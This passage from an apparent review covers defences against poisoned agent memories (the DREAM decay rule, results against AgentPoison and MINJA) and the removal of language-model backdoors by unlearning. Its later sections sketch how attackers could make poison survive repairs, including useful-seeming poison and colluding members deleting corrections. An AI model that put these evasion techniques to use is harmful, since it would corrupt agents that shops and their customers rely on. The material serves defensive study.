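4. It lowers the weights of suspicious memories and raises those of stable memories that have been useful in earlier tasks.

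The weight $w$ falls according to

$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

Here $s$ is a suspicion score that builds up over several rounds, and $c$ measures how useful and reliable the memory has been. The constants $\lambda_0$ and $k$ set how fast the memory's weight falls. With $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, which worked best for one of the agents tested, a memory with $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0$ has $\lambda = 1.2$. Its weight falls from 1 to 0.30 after one round and to 0.09 after two. The false refund note, with a similarity of 0.80, would then score 0.07.

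The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini. Accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the agent answered correctly.

| Task and attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, AgentPoison | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| Health records, MINJA | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| General questions, AgentPoison | 60.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
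| General questions, MINJA | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

These results are strong, but DREAM wasn't the best defence in every test. On general questions with MINJA, a language model auditing the agent did better, reducing attack success to 0%.

DREAM also ran faster and used fewer tokens than the other defences. It answered ten questions in 178 seconds with about 46,000 tokens, while the others took 214 to 433 seconds and used 57,000 to 75,000 tokens. It is unclear whether DREAM's figures include the offline rounds, so its totals could be higher.

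Performance depends heavily on the settings. On general questions, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 32.4% when $k$ was too large, and the two agents performed best with different settings. One test of the scoring method is also hard to explain. The score has three parts, and the third is a mathematical function of the first. On health records, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time with only the first part and 2.1% with only the second, but 77% with those two together. If the parts detect poison, combining two that work shouldn't make the defence fail.

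The update rule could also weaken harmless memories. Taken literally, it raises a memory's weight only if the memory is both stable and useful enough, and lowers every other weight. A correct refund rule that the agent has rarely needed might have $s = 0$ and $c = 0$. Its weight would fall to 0.67 after one round and 0.30 after three, so a false note with a better record of usefulness could outrank it. The paper describes the decay as applying to suspicious memories, so the software may treat rare but harmless ones differently. If it doesn't, DREAM could activate poison by weakening the correct memories that suppress it.

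### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

A model's weights contain no individual records to delete, and most methods for removing a backdoor require knowing its trigger. However, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others.

The researchers worked with six language models of about 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, each activated by a particular sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on text where ordinary writing followed the trigger.

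In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text without triggers didn't suppress it, so the model hadn't simply forgotten its backdoors. The effect also appeared in models whose developers had added the French and German backdoors during original training.

To explain this, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changed during a removal. The more closely this pattern of changes resembled the pattern from removing another backdoor directly, the less often that other backdoor tended to work afterward, with average rank correlations between 0.875 and 0.945 for the Llama and Qwen models.

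They suggest using this as a defence, in which a developer adds known backdoors to a model and then removes them, hoping to remove unknown ones too. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others, so the method can miss some kinds. All the triggers were sequences of three odd words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd words, and a trigger in another form might survive. The defence could also leave an extra backdoor in the model if the removal failed.

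The repair data could itself become a suppressor, because it pairs a trigger with normal behaviour, just as camouflage samples do. If one member of a federation contributed the repair data and then left, retraining without it should bring back the backdoor, provided another member's poison was still in the training data. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the same argument as the original camouflage attack. A federation could reduce the risk by keeping its repair data separate from anything a member can withdraw.

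### Delete, quarantine, weaken or roll back?

An operator who finds a poisoned memory can delete it, quarantine it where the agent can't read it, lower its weight as DREAM does, or restore an earlier version of the store. The table compares the risks. Apart from the remaining copies and lost corrections discussed earlier, most of these risks are inferences from how the methods work.

| Action | What it could leave behind | What it could activate |
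|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Summaries, copies and decisions based on the poison | Another false note that moves up, or one that a wrongly deleted record was correcting |
| Quarantine | The original record, plus the same summaries and copies | The same notes as deletion, until somebody restores the hidden record |
| Lower weight | The whole record, still available to the agent | A note that a weakened correction had suppressed, or the weakened poison itself after later deletions |
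| Rollback | Poison from before the saved version | Older poison whose correction came after the saved version |

Quarantine is usually the safest first step because the operator can reverse it immediately. If the shop hides the wrong record and the agent starts approving late refunds, an employee can restore the record. But hiding a correction can still do harm until someone restores it. Quarantine also doesn't satisfy a person's request for erasure, and it protects only agents that stop using quarantined records.

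Lowering a poisoned memory's weight can make retrieval harder to predict, although it may look gentler than deleting the memory. Suppose the false refund note now scores 0.07 and three harmless records each score 0.30. If customers later have those three records deleted, the false note may become the best remaining match. A minimum retrieval score would prevent this if the operator applied it after the weights.

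A full rollback is the least selective of the four. *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a narrower alternative that aims to remove the future influence of compromised records while keeping harmless state. Someone must first identify the suspicious records, and the paper doesn't propose a way to do this. Dependency graphs like the one in agentic unlearning could help an operator trace what came from those records.

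The shop could try whichever repair it chooses on a copy first, as it did with Ms Ortiz's request. The test should check whether the false note has stopped affecting answers and whether any other record has started to.

### Repairs across several owners, and attackers who expect them

None of these studies reports a test of repair across agents with different owners. DREAM's multi-agent test comes closest. After someone had inserted malicious information, DREAM raised the success rate of a team of agents from 70.7% to 93.0%, compared with 90.0% for the language-model auditor. But the agents were working together, and the test didn't divide control of their memories between organisations. MUTE quarantines data across several clients, but its experiments didn't include an attacker.

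The studies also don't report tests against an attacker who designs poison to survive the repair being tested. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, so that removing other backdoors wouldn't affect it. Against DREAM, an attacker might make a poisoned memory helpful on ordinary tasks, since a high usefulness score slows its decay. With $c = 0.9$, the suspicious memory in the earlier example would keep 89% of its weight after one round instead of 30%.

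An attacker might use the repair to remove a correction. Two colluding members of the retailers' consortium could again have one submit the false note and the other its correction, then make the member with the correction look compromised. If the coordinator deletes everything from that member, the correction disappears and the false note remains, without anyone sending a deletion request.

A preview could also expose this problem, but each retailer would have to run one on its own memory store. The false note might rank fourth for one agent and second for another, so a repair that is harmless in the coordinator's test could still activate the note elsewhere.
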